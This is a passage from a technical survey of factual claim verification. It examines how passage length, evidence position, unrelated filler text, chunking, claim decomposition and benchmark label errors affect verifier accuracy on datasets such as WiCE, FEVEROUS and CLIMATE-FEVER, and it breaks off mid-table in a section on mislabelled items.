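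The position of the relevant sentences also matters. They may be at the start of the passage or deep inside it, and next to each other or pages apart. Even a collection with long passages may not test the effect of position much. According to *MiniCheck*, for example, the sets in LLM-AggreFact do not require a verifier to combine evidence from widely separated places.

Claims also differ in how hard they are to infer from the evidence. Kamoi and colleagues took 50 claims each from WiCE and FEVER, all at least partially supported, and sorted them by the hardest step each required. In WiCE, 68% of the claims needed an inference, compared with 24% in FEVER. A typical FEVER inference is that Wilhelmina Slater is a person, because the evidence describes her as a character in the television series *Ugly Betty*. One WiCE claim is that a fighter named Young faced Kedzie "again" in a title rematch.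 The evidence includes an announcement of the title fight and mentions that both women had competed in a reality show the year before, so the reader has to infer that they had already fought each other. Shortening the article to these sentences would not make that inference easier.

The samples are small, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 13 points, but the 44-point gap is far too wide to be due to chance. WiCE therefore has more text than FEVER, more sentences to combine and more inferences to make. A lower score on WiCE could come from any of these differences, or from its many partially supported claims.

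BioNLI's abstracts are short, but they contain little that a reader can skip, and their conclusions often draw on several results.

### Words and tokens

Papers do not always measure evidence length in the same unit. Roy Dipta and Ferraro report that WiCE's passages average 1,316 words, while *MiniCheck* lists 1,683 for what should be the same 358 test claims. The averages that Kamoi and colleagues report come to 1,673.

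The passages are probably the same but counted differently. Splitting a text at its spaces counts only words, while NLTK, a common Python toolkit for language processing, also counts commas, full stops and brackets as separate items. *MiniCheck* names NLTK as the tool for measuring its own training documents, so its WiCE counts probably come from NLTK too. The claim lengths fit this explanation, since Roy Dipta and Ferraro count 24 words per claim and *MiniCheck* counts 28.

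Language models process text in a third unit, the token. Ordinary English has roughly four tokens for every three words, so an average WiCE passage would be about 1,750 tokens. Biomedical text usually needs more tokens per word because the names of chemicals and genes break into many pieces, so BioNLI's abstracts are probably closer in length to FEVER's passages when measured in tokens than in words.

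Benchmark builders can avoid confusion about evidence length by naming the unit and the tool used to measure it. Reporting the median and maximum lengths also helps, because a few very long pages can raise the average.

### Adding unrelated text

Bernardelle and colleagues kept the claims and the evidence the same and changed only the text around them. They took claims from three datasets and reduced the labels to supported and refuted:

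- HOVER (4,000 claims).
- FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that also draws on tables and other structured information in Wikipedia (a sample of 4,000).
- CLIMATE-FEVER (907 claims).

For each claim, they joined the gold evidence into a single block and placed it inside text from Wikipedia's article on llamas, for a total length of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens. They inserted the block at one of eleven depths, from the beginning (0%) to the end (100%) in steps of ten percentage points. This gave 44 combinations of length and depth for each of five models.

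They also ran the models with no filler, once with the claim alone and once with the claim and its evidence. The two figures in each cell are the accuracies, in percent, without and with the evidence:

| Model | HOVER | FEVEROUS | CLIMATE-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55 → 61 | 62 → 76 | 72 → 80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 → 63 | 62 → 82 | 75 → 79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61 → 63 | 61 → 81 | 79 → 83 |
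| Qwen3-32B | 64 → 65 | 64 → 82 | 82 → 85 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58 → 63 | 62 → 82 | 83 → 84 |

These scores determine how much the filler test can show. On CLIMATE-FEVER, Llama-3.1-70B gained only one point from the evidence, so it would do almost as well if it ignored the passage. The gains on HOVER are also small, and no model got more than 65% right even with the evidence. FEVEROUS is the most informative of the three because the evidence added 14 to 20 points there.

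The next table gives the accuracies on FEVEROUS with filler, again in percent. Each range runs from the worst to the best of the four lengths:

| Model | Evidence without filler | Evidence at the start | Evidence in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 56–70 | 46–53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82 | 69–75 | 52–63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81 | 79–80 | 55–69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82 | 80–84 | 76–83 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82 | 83–84 | 71–83 |

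Most models did best with the evidence at the start or end of the text, an effect that question-answering researchers call "lost in the middle". For the smaller models, the presence of filler mattered more than its amount. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 82% to 63%, barely above its score without evidence, when the evidence was in the middle of 2,048 tokens. It fell another 11 points when the text was eight times as long, at 16,384 tokens.

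Adding 2,048 tokens of filler barely affected Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy, but longer texts reduced it more. The largest drop came with the evidence at a depth of 70%, where accuracy fell from 83% at 2,048 tokens to 64% at 8,192. Evidence raises this model's accuracy on FEVEROUS by 20 points, but only two of those points remained at that depth and length. This is the worst of many combinations, so it overstates the usual problem. It doesn't seem to be a fluke, though, because the model's lowest scores at depths of 60% and 80% were also at 8,192 tokens, where it scored 67% and 70%.

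Llama-3.1-70B was less accurate with 8,192 tokens than with 16,384 at most depths past the middle. Qwen3-32B's accuracy didn't steadily decline with length either. On FEVEROUS, it did best with the longest text at most depths, scoring 81% to 83%, about the same as without filler. It nearly always did worst at 4,096 tokens, where its accuracy fell to 70% at one depth. The smaller Qwen3-8B also dipped at 4,096 tokens.

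Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that the dip is related to how these models distribute attention or to their training. It could also come from how the prompts of that length were constructed. Whatever the cause, testing a verifier at only two lengths is not enough to show how length affects its accuracy. Qwen3-32B's accuracy falls sharply between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens but is higher again at 16,384, so a two-length test could suggest that length hurts or helps, depending on which lengths were chosen.

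### Scores below guessing

Some of the results on CLIMATE-FEVER are too low for simple confusion to explain, since guessing at random between two labels would get 50%. With the evidence at a depth of 80%, Qwen2.5-7B got 44% of claims right at 2,048 tokens and 33% at 16,384, compared with 75% when it saw the claim alone. Llama-3.1-70B got 83% with the claim alone, 65% at its best length and 44% at its worst.

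About 72% of these claims are supported, so a verifier that always answered "refuted" would score 28%, close to Qwen2.5-7B's 33%. At 33% accuracy, the model accepted at most 46% of the supported claims, or only 11% if it still rejected 90% of the refuted ones. Models probably answered "refuted" when they failed to notice the evidence among the text about llamas, since "not enough information" was not an option. Unreadable answers counted as errors could also explain the low accuracy.

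Bernardelle and colleagues found CLIMATE-FEVER the most sensitive of the three datasets to length and position. This may be partly because most of its claims are supported, so a drift towards "refuted" lowers accuracy more. On a set with even labels, the same drift can lower accuracy only to about 50%, and the three smaller models' worst scores on FEVEROUS are around that level. Recall for each label would show whether this explanation is right, but the study reports only accuracy for the runs with filler.

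The same drift may have affected Qwen3-32B, the steadiest of the five models. Bernardelle and colleagues write that its average accuracy stayed above its claim-only score at every depth and length. This is clearly true on FEVEROUS, but with the correct evidence at a depth of 80%, the model scored at most 57% on HOVER and 77% on CLIMATE-FEVER, below the 64% and 82% it scored with the claim alone.

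### What filler cannot test

A major advantage of unrelated filler is that the original labels remain valid at every length. For example, nothing in an article about llamas supports or refutes a claim about sea levels.

The llama article used as filler is also unlike anything a verifier has to read in practice. The rest of a real page is about the same people and events as the evidence. If a claim gives the year of a singer's second album, the page may also give the years of the first and third, and a verifier can pick the wrong one. The filler makes the task too easy in this respect, because only the evidence is on the right subject.

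In another respect, the test may be too hard, because a passage almost entirely about llamas might lead a model to treat it as the wrong document and reject the claim. A long article on the right subject would not have this effect, so it is hard to predict from these results whether the same models would do better or worse on a real page of 8,000 tokens.

The experiment also kept the gold evidence together in one block, which makes HOVER easier because that dataset is designed to spread evidence over several pages. It varied the amount of text and the position of the evidence, but not the distance between the sentences a verifier has to combine.

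### Finding the evidence in WiCE

Kamoi and colleagues compared how well their best verifier on WiCE, a T5-3B model trained on ANLI and then on WiCE, performed when given the whole cited page and when given only the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence. Its accuracy on whole claims was 79.1% with the page and 84.4% with the marked sentences. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because providing the marked sentences also removed the need to find the evidence.

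The amount of text the model read at one time did not change. T5-3B reads long pages in chunks of at most 256 tokens, and Kamoi and colleagues padded the marked sentences to that size with random sentences from the same page, so that the passage's length would not reveal the label. The 5.3-point gain therefore reflects how much the model loses because the evidence is hard to find or lies in separate chunks.

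Some of the gain in the second run could come from checking fewer chunks. An average page comes to about seven chunks, but the second run had only three per claim. The verifier accepts a claim if any chunk seems to support it, so fewer chunks mean fewer chances to accept an unsupported claim by mistake.

People who labelled 50 of the test claims got 92% right. The model was about 13 points behind them with the full page and still 8 points behind when given the evidence, so finding the evidence was the smaller part of the problem. GPT-4's 2023 results show this more clearly. It got 77% right on the first 100 claims of this test and 92% right on 100 subclaims. The passages were about 256 tokens long in both cases, so the difference must come from the claims.

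Cutting a passage down can also remove useful context. A sentence such as "She won it again the following year" is evidence only for a reader who knows who "she" is and what she won. Kamoi and colleagues trained a version of T5-3B to pick out the evidence sentences one at a time. Its F1 was 49.0 when given each sentence alone and 67.4 when also given 128 tokens of the surrounding text.

A model can give a wrong verdict on a long passage without overlooking the evidence. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) studied language-model classifiers that choose among fixed answers without writing text. They trained a simple probe that ranks a document's sentences by the classifier's attention to them. Across seven datasets, including SciFact, the probe could identify the evidence that annotators had marked even when the classifier's answer was wrong. The documents averaged only about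 37 sentences or similar units, so it is unclear whether this also holds for whole reports or papers.

### Long documents and current models

The models in the filler study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones handle long documents much better. Some evidence for this comes from *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on a related task, answering 1,452 questions about charts, tables and page layouts in real PDFs. The models received images of the pages and wrote answers, which another model marked against reference answers, giving half a point for partly correct ones. The documents average 102 pages, except for the chart questions, which use single pages.

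Each model answered under four conditions. It received the question alone, the pages that annotators had marked as evidence, three pages that a search system had picked, or the whole document. These are the scores of six of the models, in percent:

| Model | Question alone | Gold pages | Three retrieved pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 78.9 |
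| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 74.0 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 13.2 | 73.9 | 66.4 | 53.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, lost 18 points when given the whole document instead of only the gold pages. Claude Opus 5.5 lost fewer than three and GPT-6 Astra fewer than five. Newer models do not always handle long documents better, since MUSE Glimmer 30B, an open-weight model from 2026, did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro with the gold pages but lost almost 21 points on whole documents. The four strongest models did better with the whole document than with three retrieved pages, because the search sometimes missed the page with the answer.

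These scores are much better than the CLIMATE-FEVER scores for studying how models use evidence. No model answered more than about a fifth of the questions correctly without the document, so nearly all of the other correct answers depend on reading it.

In the "all pages" condition, however, models read only documents of up to eight pages in one go. They read longer ones in batches and then combined their notes, so the loss includes any mistakes in taking and combining notes. It may also include an effect of the procedure itself. In a separate comparison with GPT-5.4, the score on chart questions was five points lower with all pages than with the gold pages, even though chart documents have only one page and the model saw the same image both times. The loss was 6.4 points on tables and 8.1 points on page layouts, where the documents are longer. If the procedure lowered all these scores by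 about five points, length would account for only one to three points. Each difference is based on a few hundred questions, so this split is very rough.

The three retrieved pages all come from the same document, so they are a small test of whether related text distracts the models. When these pages included all the gold pages, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra did nearly as well as with the gold pages alone. The Gemini models, both from the 2.5 generation, still did much worse. They often cited the right page but took the wrong value from it, an error that unrelated text would not cause.

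Longer documents also made the search harder. One retrieval system placed 88% of the gold pages among its first three results for documents of up to 20 pages, and 79% for documents of 101 to 300 pages. For a system that searched only the text, the share fell from 77% to 53%.

The type of content on the page affected accuracy more than any of these factors. Given the gold pages, the nine models averaged 29% on tables from financial reports and 74% on tables from academic and scientific documents. When Sourati and colleagues added a typed copy of the tables, GPT-5.4's score on the financial ones rose from 28% to 69%. Financial reports are usually long, so if a benchmark compared them with short articles, errors caused by the tables might easily be mistaken for effects of length.

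It is unclear how far these results apply to claim verification. Answering a question means finding one value or passage, but rejecting a claim can require checking every page to establish that nothing supports it, so document length should matter more. The results also suggest that old findings about long passages, including those from the filler study, are weak evidence of how the best current models perform.

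### A test that isolates length

To measure the effect of length, a researcher has to give the same claims, with the same labels, to the same verifier with passages of several lengths. WiCE would be a reasonable starting point because its annotators judged whole pages and marked the evidence. The test could work like this:

1. Run the verifier on the claims alone, to see how many it gets right without any passage.
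2. Make the shortest passage from the marked sentences and a few sentences around them. For claims without marked sentences, use the part of the page that is closest to the claim in wording.
3. Lengthen each passage in steps, for example to 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words, by adding more of the same page. Each version should contain all of the shorter one.
4. Make a second series of the same lengths with unrelated text. The difference between the two series shows how much the related text distracts the verifier.
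5. Vary the position of the evidence separately, since adding text only after it would leave the evidence at the start of every long passage.
6. Use the same prompt throughout, and report both recalls at every length.

The labels need some checking when the evidence changes length. If a whole page doesn't support a claim, a part of it normally doesn't either, so an unsupported claim can keep its label in the shorter versions. The exception is a page that supports the claim in one place and contradicts it in another, because a cut could remove the contradiction. A supported claim keeps its label as long as all the necessary sentences remain. Adding text from other pages on the same subject is riskier, because it may contain the missing support for an unsupported claim.

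This design leaves the number of sentences needed to verify a claim unchanged. To vary that too, a researcher could adapt the method *MiniCheck* used to create training data. *MiniCheck* had GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact in a claim, so that the fact followed only from both together, and then write a document around them. GPT-4 then wrote the document again without one of the sentences, and *MiniCheck* discarded the 53% of new documents that still supported the claim. A researcher could place the two sentences side by side or far apart in a document of any length. A person would need to check the labels, since only about 80% were right in a sample of *MiniCheck*'s documents.

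Both recalls are necessary because length may affect them in opposite directions. Take an imaginary verifier that overlooks more evidence in long passages and therefore rejects more claims:

| | Short passages | Long passages |
|---|---|---|
| Supported recall | 90% | 70% |
| Unsupported recall | 70% | 85% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 77.5% |
| Accuracy with 31% of claims supported | 76% | 80% |
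| Accuracy with 69% of claims supported | 84% | 75% |

This verifier would seem to benefit from longer passages on a set with WiCE's label balance, but to lose nine points on a set with the opposite balance. Balanced accuracy falls slightly in both cases, but it doesn't show the 20-point drop in recall on supported claims.

WiCE is just about large enough for such a test. Its development and test sets together have 707 claims, about 226 of them supported. If the verifier is correct at only one of two lengths for 15% of the claims, a paired comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about four percentage points in accuracy, five in recall on unsupported claims and seven in recall on supported claims. Testing five lengths with both kinds of added text would take at most 7,070 verdicts for each position of the evidence.

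## Splitting long evidence into chunks

Many small verifiers can read only a few hundred words at a time, and an average WiCE page is several times longer than that. Cutting off the end of the page might remove the evidence. The usual method is to divide the passage into sentences or chunks, score the claim against each piece, and keep the highest score:

score(claim, passage) = max over all pieces p of score(claim, p)

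The claim counts as supported if this score is above the verifier's threshold, so one convincing piece is enough.

### From summaries to contracts

The method comes from work on checking summaries. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) suspected that entailment models were poor at finding errors in summaries because the texts were too long for models trained on pairs of single sentences. In one example, a four-sentence document supports the first two sentences of a summary but not the third. A model that read both texts whole gave a 91% probability that the document supported the summary. When the model compared the texts sentence by sentence, each summary sentence's highest score was 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, respectively. The summary's score is the average, 0.67, and the 0.04 marks the unsupported sentence.

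Splitting helped some models much more than others. One model, trained on a standard entailment dataset, had a balanced accuracy of 57.4% when it compared each summary sentence with the whole document, and 70.3% when it used one document sentence at a time. A model that had also trained on VitaminC, a set of claims about Wikipedia, did not benefit, scoring 73.1% with whole documents and 72.1% with single sentences.

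Pieces of evidence can also be too small for the claim. The first model scored only 58.7% when it judged whole summaries against single sentences from the document, because one sentence rarely supports a whole summary.

*Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (Schuster, Chen and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to longer documents and three labels. The verifier keeps the highest support score and the highest contradiction score, which may come from different sentences. The larger score determines the verdict if it is above 0.5, and otherwise the claim is labeled neutral. On short claims with passages over 512 tokens long, the verifier's F1 was 0.21 when it read only the beginning of the passage and 0.41 when it read every sentence separately. For short claims with passages that fit within the model's input limit, Schuster and colleagues recommend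 reading the whole text, unless the user needs to see which sentence determined the verdict.

### More pieces, more false support

Each piece is another chance to accept an unsupported claim by mistake. If the verifier wrongly accepts a claim on a fraction f of pieces, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n pieces is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the verifier errs on 3% of chunks, a page of seven chunks gets a false "supported" verdict 19% of the time. If it errs on only 1% of sentences, a page of 120 sentences gets a false "supported" verdict 70% of the time. To keep the page's false-verdict rate at 5%, the verifier could err on at most 0.7% of chunks or 0.04% of sentences.

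Errors on chunks from the same page are correlated, because the chunks cover the same subject and a claim that misleads the verifier in one is more likely to mislead it in another. If the errors always occurred together, the error rate for seven chunks would be 3%, the same as for one. The true rate is therefore probably between 3% and 19%.

The same threshold also becomes more lenient as passages get longer, since the highest of 120 scores tends to be higher than the highest of ten. A threshold chosen on short passages may be too low for long ones. This effect probably influenced WiCE, because the filter that removed easy claims accepted a subclaim if any chunk seemed to support it. Unsupported claims with long pages had more chances to be removed by mistake.

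Laban and colleagues also worried that one stray high score could decide the result, so in a second version of their verifier they replaced the maximum with a small trained layer that uses the distribution of all the scores. This raised the average balanced accuracy on their six test sets from 72.1% to 74.4%. On LLM-AggreFact, however, *MiniCheck* reports 67.9% for the version with the maximum, well above the trained version (SummaC-CV), which the fixed threshold didn't suit.

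### Evidence in two places

Splitting can also make a supported claim impossible to verify. The WiCE claim that Young fought Kedzie "again" depends on the announcement of their title fight and on a mention of the reality show where they had met before. If these are in different chunks, neither chunk supports the claim.

The chance that chunking separates two evidence sentences depends on how far apart they are. A chunk of 256 tokens holds about 18 WiCE sentences. If chunk boundaries fall at random, neighbouring sentences are split about 6% of the time, sentences nine apart 50% of the time, and sentences 18 or more apart always. A verifier that reads one sentence at a time may misjudge any claim that needs two.

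The same problem occurs when a claim draws on two documents, because the verifier would need both in the same input. *MiniCheck* counts a claim as supported if any one document supports it, and found no need to combine documents in the datasets it studied.

### Sentences and chunks on WiCE

Kamoi and colleagues compared sentences with chunks of up to 256 tokens in 2023. Their best verifier, T5-3B trained on ANLI and WiCE, labelled 62.8% of claims correctly by sentence and 79.1% by chunk. The two recalls follow from the published accuracy and F1:

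| Training data and pieces | Accuracy | Supported recall | Unsupported recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, sentences | 41.9% | 86.5% | 21.9% |
| ANLI, chunks | 75.1% | 72.1% | 76.5% |
| ANLI and WiCE, sentences | 62.8% | 82.9% | 53.8% |
| ANLI and WiCE, chunks | 79.1% | 87.4% | 75.3% |

Most of the difference is in unsupported recall. The model trained only on ANLI accepted 78% of unsupported claims when it read the page sentence by sentence. With 120 independent sentences, an error rate of 1.3% per sentence would produce this result. After training on WiCE, the implied error rates are about 0.5% per sentence and 4% per chunk. The verifier is therefore more reliable on a single sentence than on a chunk, but it still makes more errors over the whole page when it reads sentence by sentence.

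With single-sentence chunks, supported recall fell by less than five points in the trained model and rose in the other, even though WiCE's claims have about three evidence sentences each. The models probably accepted some supported claims for the wrong reason, because one sentence supported part of the claim or merely resembled it.

The difference was smaller for subclaims, where the trained model got 77.3% right with evidence split into sentences and 85.0% with chunks. Subclaims contain less information, so a single sentence is more often enough to check them. This may also be why splitting by sentence worked well for news summaries, which often stay close to one sentence of the article.

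### One verifier with and without chunks

T5-3B could only process the page in pieces, so its results don't show how it would have done with the whole text. Godbole and Jia tested the effect of splitting on Bespoke-7B, which can handle long documents. They ran it with and without dividing documents into 500-word chunks, and compared the verdicts on documents longer than 500 words.

Chunking lowered the share of "supported" verdicts by about six percentage points on average. Recall for supported claims fell on all 12 datasets with documents of that length, while recall for unsupported claims rose on 11 and stayed the same on the other. Balanced accuracy fell on nine datasets, rose on two and didn't change on one.

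The error arithmetic alone would suggest the opposite, since more chunks should lead to more acceptances. But an average WiCE page has only about four 500-word chunks, so there are few extra chances for error. Losing evidence scattered across chunks seems to have mattered more. A verifier that reads the whole document may also accept some unsupported claims by combining statements that don't belong together, which splitting the document would prevent.

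Godbole and Jia also devised a measure for finding the claims most at risk. They calculate the share of a claim's two-word sequences that appear in the document, then subtract the highest share found in any single chunk. If six of a claim's ten sequences appear in the document and the chunk with the most contains four, the result is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A result of zero means that one chunk contains as many of the sequences as the whole document.

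When the result was above zero, chunking changed more than 10% of all verdicts from supported to unsupported on eight of 11 datasets. It changed fewer than 5% from unsupported to supported. When the result was zero, fewer than 10% of verdicts changed on nine of the 11.

The measure needs neither labels nor a verifier, so a benchmark builder can calculate it for every claim. But because it only compares wording, it will miss evidence that paraphrases the claim, and a common phrase such as "of the" in a distant chunk can inflate the result.

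### When chunking raises accuracy

Because chunking lowers one recall and raises the other, its effect on plain accuracy depends on the label balance. If supported recall falls by L points and unsupported recall rises by G points, chunking raises accuracy only when the share of supported claims is below

G / (L + G)

The next table gives this break-even share for five of Godbole and Jia's datasets. The last column shows the actual share of supported claims among the long documents, calculated from the recalls and the share of "supported" verdicts.

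| Test set | Supported recall | Unsupported recall | Break-even share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 84.4 → 63.3 | 86.5 → 90.6 | 16% | 33% |
| RAGTruth, business descriptions | 80.9 → 71.5 | 82.7 → 85.9 | 25% | 85% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 90.6 → 82.0 | 63.7 → 69.6 | 41% | 82% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 91.6 → 83.8 | 52.5 → 60.2 | 50% | 80% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 92.3 → 83.0 | 24.4 → 37.8 | 59% | 84% |

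In all five sets, the actual share is above the break-even share, so chunking lowers accuracy. On AggreFact-CNN, accuracy falls from about 82% to 76%, even though balanced accuracy rises from 58.4% to 60.4%. A developer who looked at only one of these metrics would decide whether to use chunking there based on which one they chose.

With the recalls from WiCE, chunking would raise accuracy by 1.6 points if 10% of the claims in a collection were supported, but lower it by 4.2 points if 33% were supported and by 17.3 points if 85% were.

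### Retrieving evidence first

A verifier can search the passage for the most relevant sentences and read them together instead of judging every piece separately. This combines evidence from distant parts of the passage and produces only one verdict, so there are fewer chances for a false "supported".

Kamoi and colleagues tried this with the seven highest-scoring sentences, since 98% of the development claims have at most seven marked sentences. Accuracy on whole claims was 79.9%, compared with 79.1% for keeping the highest chunk score, a difference of three claims out of 358. On subclaims, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 87.0%. With gold evidence, accuracy on whole claims was 84.4%, so better search could have helped.

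This search took a lot of computation because T5-3B had to score all 120 sentences before making its final judgment. Comparing sentences by similarity takes much less, but a sentence can resemble a claim without supporting or contradicting it. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a sentence that introduces a later discussion of whether the claim holds.

One study compared search methods on ContractNLI, a set of claims about contracts that average 80 sentences. When each method had found 80% of the evidence, 41% of the sentences picked by the study's verifier were relevant, compared with 31% for a similarity model and 6% for word matching. None of the methods had been trained on contracts.

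Selecting only the sentences that best support a claim also gives the verifier one-sided evidence for its final decision. Schuster and colleagues therefore combined the five sentences with the highest support scores and the five with the highest contradiction scores, then ran the verifier again on all ten. Its average F1 score for support and contradiction rose from 0.415 to 0.528. After the verifier was trained on contracts, the same step lowered the average from 0.637 to 0.619, so the second run mainly helped when the verifier had not been trained on the subject.

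*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) describes a method that combines search and splitting. The method finds the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, adds the text around them, scores each of these snippets separately and keeps the highest score. Judging five snippets instead of 120 sentences leaves far fewer chances for error, and the surrounding text helps with pronouns. But the method doesn't help when a claim needs evidence from two snippets, because it never scores them together.

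### Overlapping chunks

Overlapping chunks are less likely to separate two related sentences. If chunks of 18 sentences start every nine sentences, any two sentences up to nine apart appear together in at least one chunk. Sentences 18 or more apart never appear together.

Overlapping the chunks almost doubles their number. A page of 120 sentences would have 13 chunks instead of seven. With an error rate of 3% per chunk, the chance of a false "supported" would rise from 19% to 33% if errors were independent. The real increase should be smaller because overlapping chunks share half their text.

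*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides the document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping chunks, including the whole document. Short chunks make a single relevant sentence easier to find, and long ones keep distant sentences together. For each claim, the system keeps the strongest support and the strongest contradiction. If the contradiction is stronger than the support for any claim, the whole text gets the worst possible score.

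Looking for contradictions can correct some false support, but it also gives the verifier 31 chances to find a false contradiction, and a single one can outweigh the support for every other claim in the text. A system like this needs a threshold chosen on documents of similar length.

### Checking parts of the claim separately

Another option is to split the claim into subclaims. The WiCE sentence about Howard mentions his home, his wife and his dog. If the page covers these in three different chunks, no single chunk supports the full sentence, but a different chunk can support each subclaim.

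When a claim is split into subclaims, it counts as supported only if every subclaim does, so errors on supported subclaims add up. If the verifier recognises 95% of supported subclaims, it will accept a fully supported claim with three independent subclaims only 86% of the time. For this reason, Kamoi and colleagues combined the subclaim scores with a harmonic mean, which is less sensitive than the minimum to one wrong score. The verifier must also run once for each pair of subclaim and chunk, so a claim with three subclaims requires 21 runs if the evidence is split into seven chunks, and 360 if it is split into 120 sentences.

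Kamoi and colleagues measured the effect of splitting claims with AUROC, the chance that a random supported claim scores higher than a random unsupported one. On WiCE, splitting raised AUROC from 82.0% to 88.0% for T5-3B trained only on WiCE. For the version also trained on ANLI, AUROC rose from 88.2% to 89.7%, a gain that was not statistically significant. On long claims from a paraphrase dataset, T5-3B did slightly worse with splitting.

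*MiniCheck* found even less benefit on LLM-AggreFact. Splitting raised GPT-4's average balanced accuracy by 0.3 points, while the changes for seven specialised verifiers ranged from −3.3 to +1.2 points. It also raised the cost of the GPT-4 test from $107 to $212. Tang and colleagues advise against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy, although it may still be necessary for finding evidence.

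More recent results are also mixed. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that splitting raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model on all five of its benchmarks, with gains ranging from 0.2 points on FEVER to 25.8 on SciFact. However, the system gives the full claim the label that most of its subclaims receive, so it would accept a claim with two supported parts and one unsupported part, which the strict rule counts as unsupported. Its gains may not carry over to a benchmark like WiCE, where such claims are common.

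*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. It introduces a dataset of real claims with separate evidence for each subclaim. Splitting claims into subclaims helped when each subclaim came with its own evidence and the subclaim verdicts were reliable. With less specific evidence or unreliable verdicts, splitting had no effect or made results worse. Splitting also changes the label balance by making false labels rarer. In this dataset, 20% of claims but only 8% of subclaims are false.

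Leaving complex claims whole is also risky, since the error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that verifiers tended to accept claims with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) suggests using each verifier's confidence to decide how finely to split claims for it, because confidence closely tracked accuracy in the paper's experiments and doesn't require labelled claims.

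A verifier can also consider the parts of a claim in a single run, and Roy Dipta and Ferraro used their questions this way. Before any rewriting, the questions raised QwQ-32B's balanced accuracy on WiCE by 4.8 points with the knowledge prompt, but only by 1.0 point with the MiniCheck prompt. Results often got worse when a model answered the questions first, perhaps because the verifier then relied on wrong answers.

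### Reading the whole passage

If a verifier can handle the full length, having it read the whole passage is the best starting point. This keeps all the evidence together, and Bespoke-7B had higher balanced accuracy this way on nine of 12 datasets. The strongest current models also lose only a few points on documents of around a hundred pages, at least when answering questions. But even when text fits within a model's input limit, the model can still use it poorly, as the experiments with llama filler showed.

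A developer can check this by running the verifier on a few hundred labelled claims, with the whole passage and with two or three chunk sizes, and comparing both recalls. The sample should include claims with scattered evidence, which Godbole and Jia's measure can help find. If the passages are too long for the verifier, large overlapping chunks are a reasonable choice for claims with evidence in one place. For claims with evidence in several places, it is better to retrieve sentences and have the verifier read them together. The threshold needs to be set again whenever the number of pieces changes much. Anyone publishing scores should report the chunk size, the overlap and how the verifier combines results across chunks, since the size of the pieces alone changed T5-3B's accuracy on WiCE by 16 points.

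## Finding wrong and ambiguous labels

When a benchmark's label is wrong, a verifier loses a point for giving the correct verdict. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong, a verifier is right on a share a of the items, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the label errors. With two labels, its verdict matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

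If 6.7% of labels are wrong, a verifier that is right 95% of the time will have a measured accuracy of 0.95 × 0.933 + 0.05 × 0.067 = 89%, and a perfect verifier will have one of 93.3%. If e is the share of wrong labels, the measured gap between two verifiers is the real gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. A real lead of 5 points is therefore measured as 4.3, but the order of the verifiers stays the same.

Wrong labels can change how verifiers rank if one of them tends to repeat the annotators' mistakes. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) uses a more general formula, with a separate probability p that a model matches a wrong label. Suppose two verifiers are both right on 90% of the correctly labelled items, but one matches 10% of the wrong labels and the other matches 40%, perhaps because its training data came from the same annotators. The first is right on 90% of all items but scores 84.6% against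 the benchmark's labels, while the second is right on 88% and scores 86.7%.

### A search through 14 benchmarks

The figure of 6.7% comes from Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They sampled items from 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact and from SciFact, HOVER and CoverBench, a set of claims about tables and other complex material. A language model first removed claims that nobody could check as written, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept." That left 1,749 items, half of them supported, and the search for bad labels had three steps:

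1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every item and explained their verdicts. At least one disagreed with the label on 40% of the items.
2. Three model judges assessed the explanations. One checked that the explanation covered every part of the claim, one that the verdict followed from the reasoning, and one that each step was sound. Only 344 items had an explanation that satisfied all three.
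3. Two people read each of the 344 items along with the model's explanation. They answered whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

If both readers accepted the model's reasoning and found nothing debatable, the item counted as mislabelled, which happened for 117 items (6.7% of the collection). In 68 cases both rejected the reasoning, so the model was wrong. The remaining 159 items (9.1%) counted as ambiguous. The two readers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the items, and the team rechecked many of the disagreements to rule out simple mistakes.

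Seo and colleagues corrected the 117 labels and removed the ambiguous items, which produced a set of 1,590 items called ClearFacts. The ambiguous ones became a second set, GrayFacts. These are the macro F1 scores of the top five verifiers before and after the cleaning, with their ranks among nine:

| Verifier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
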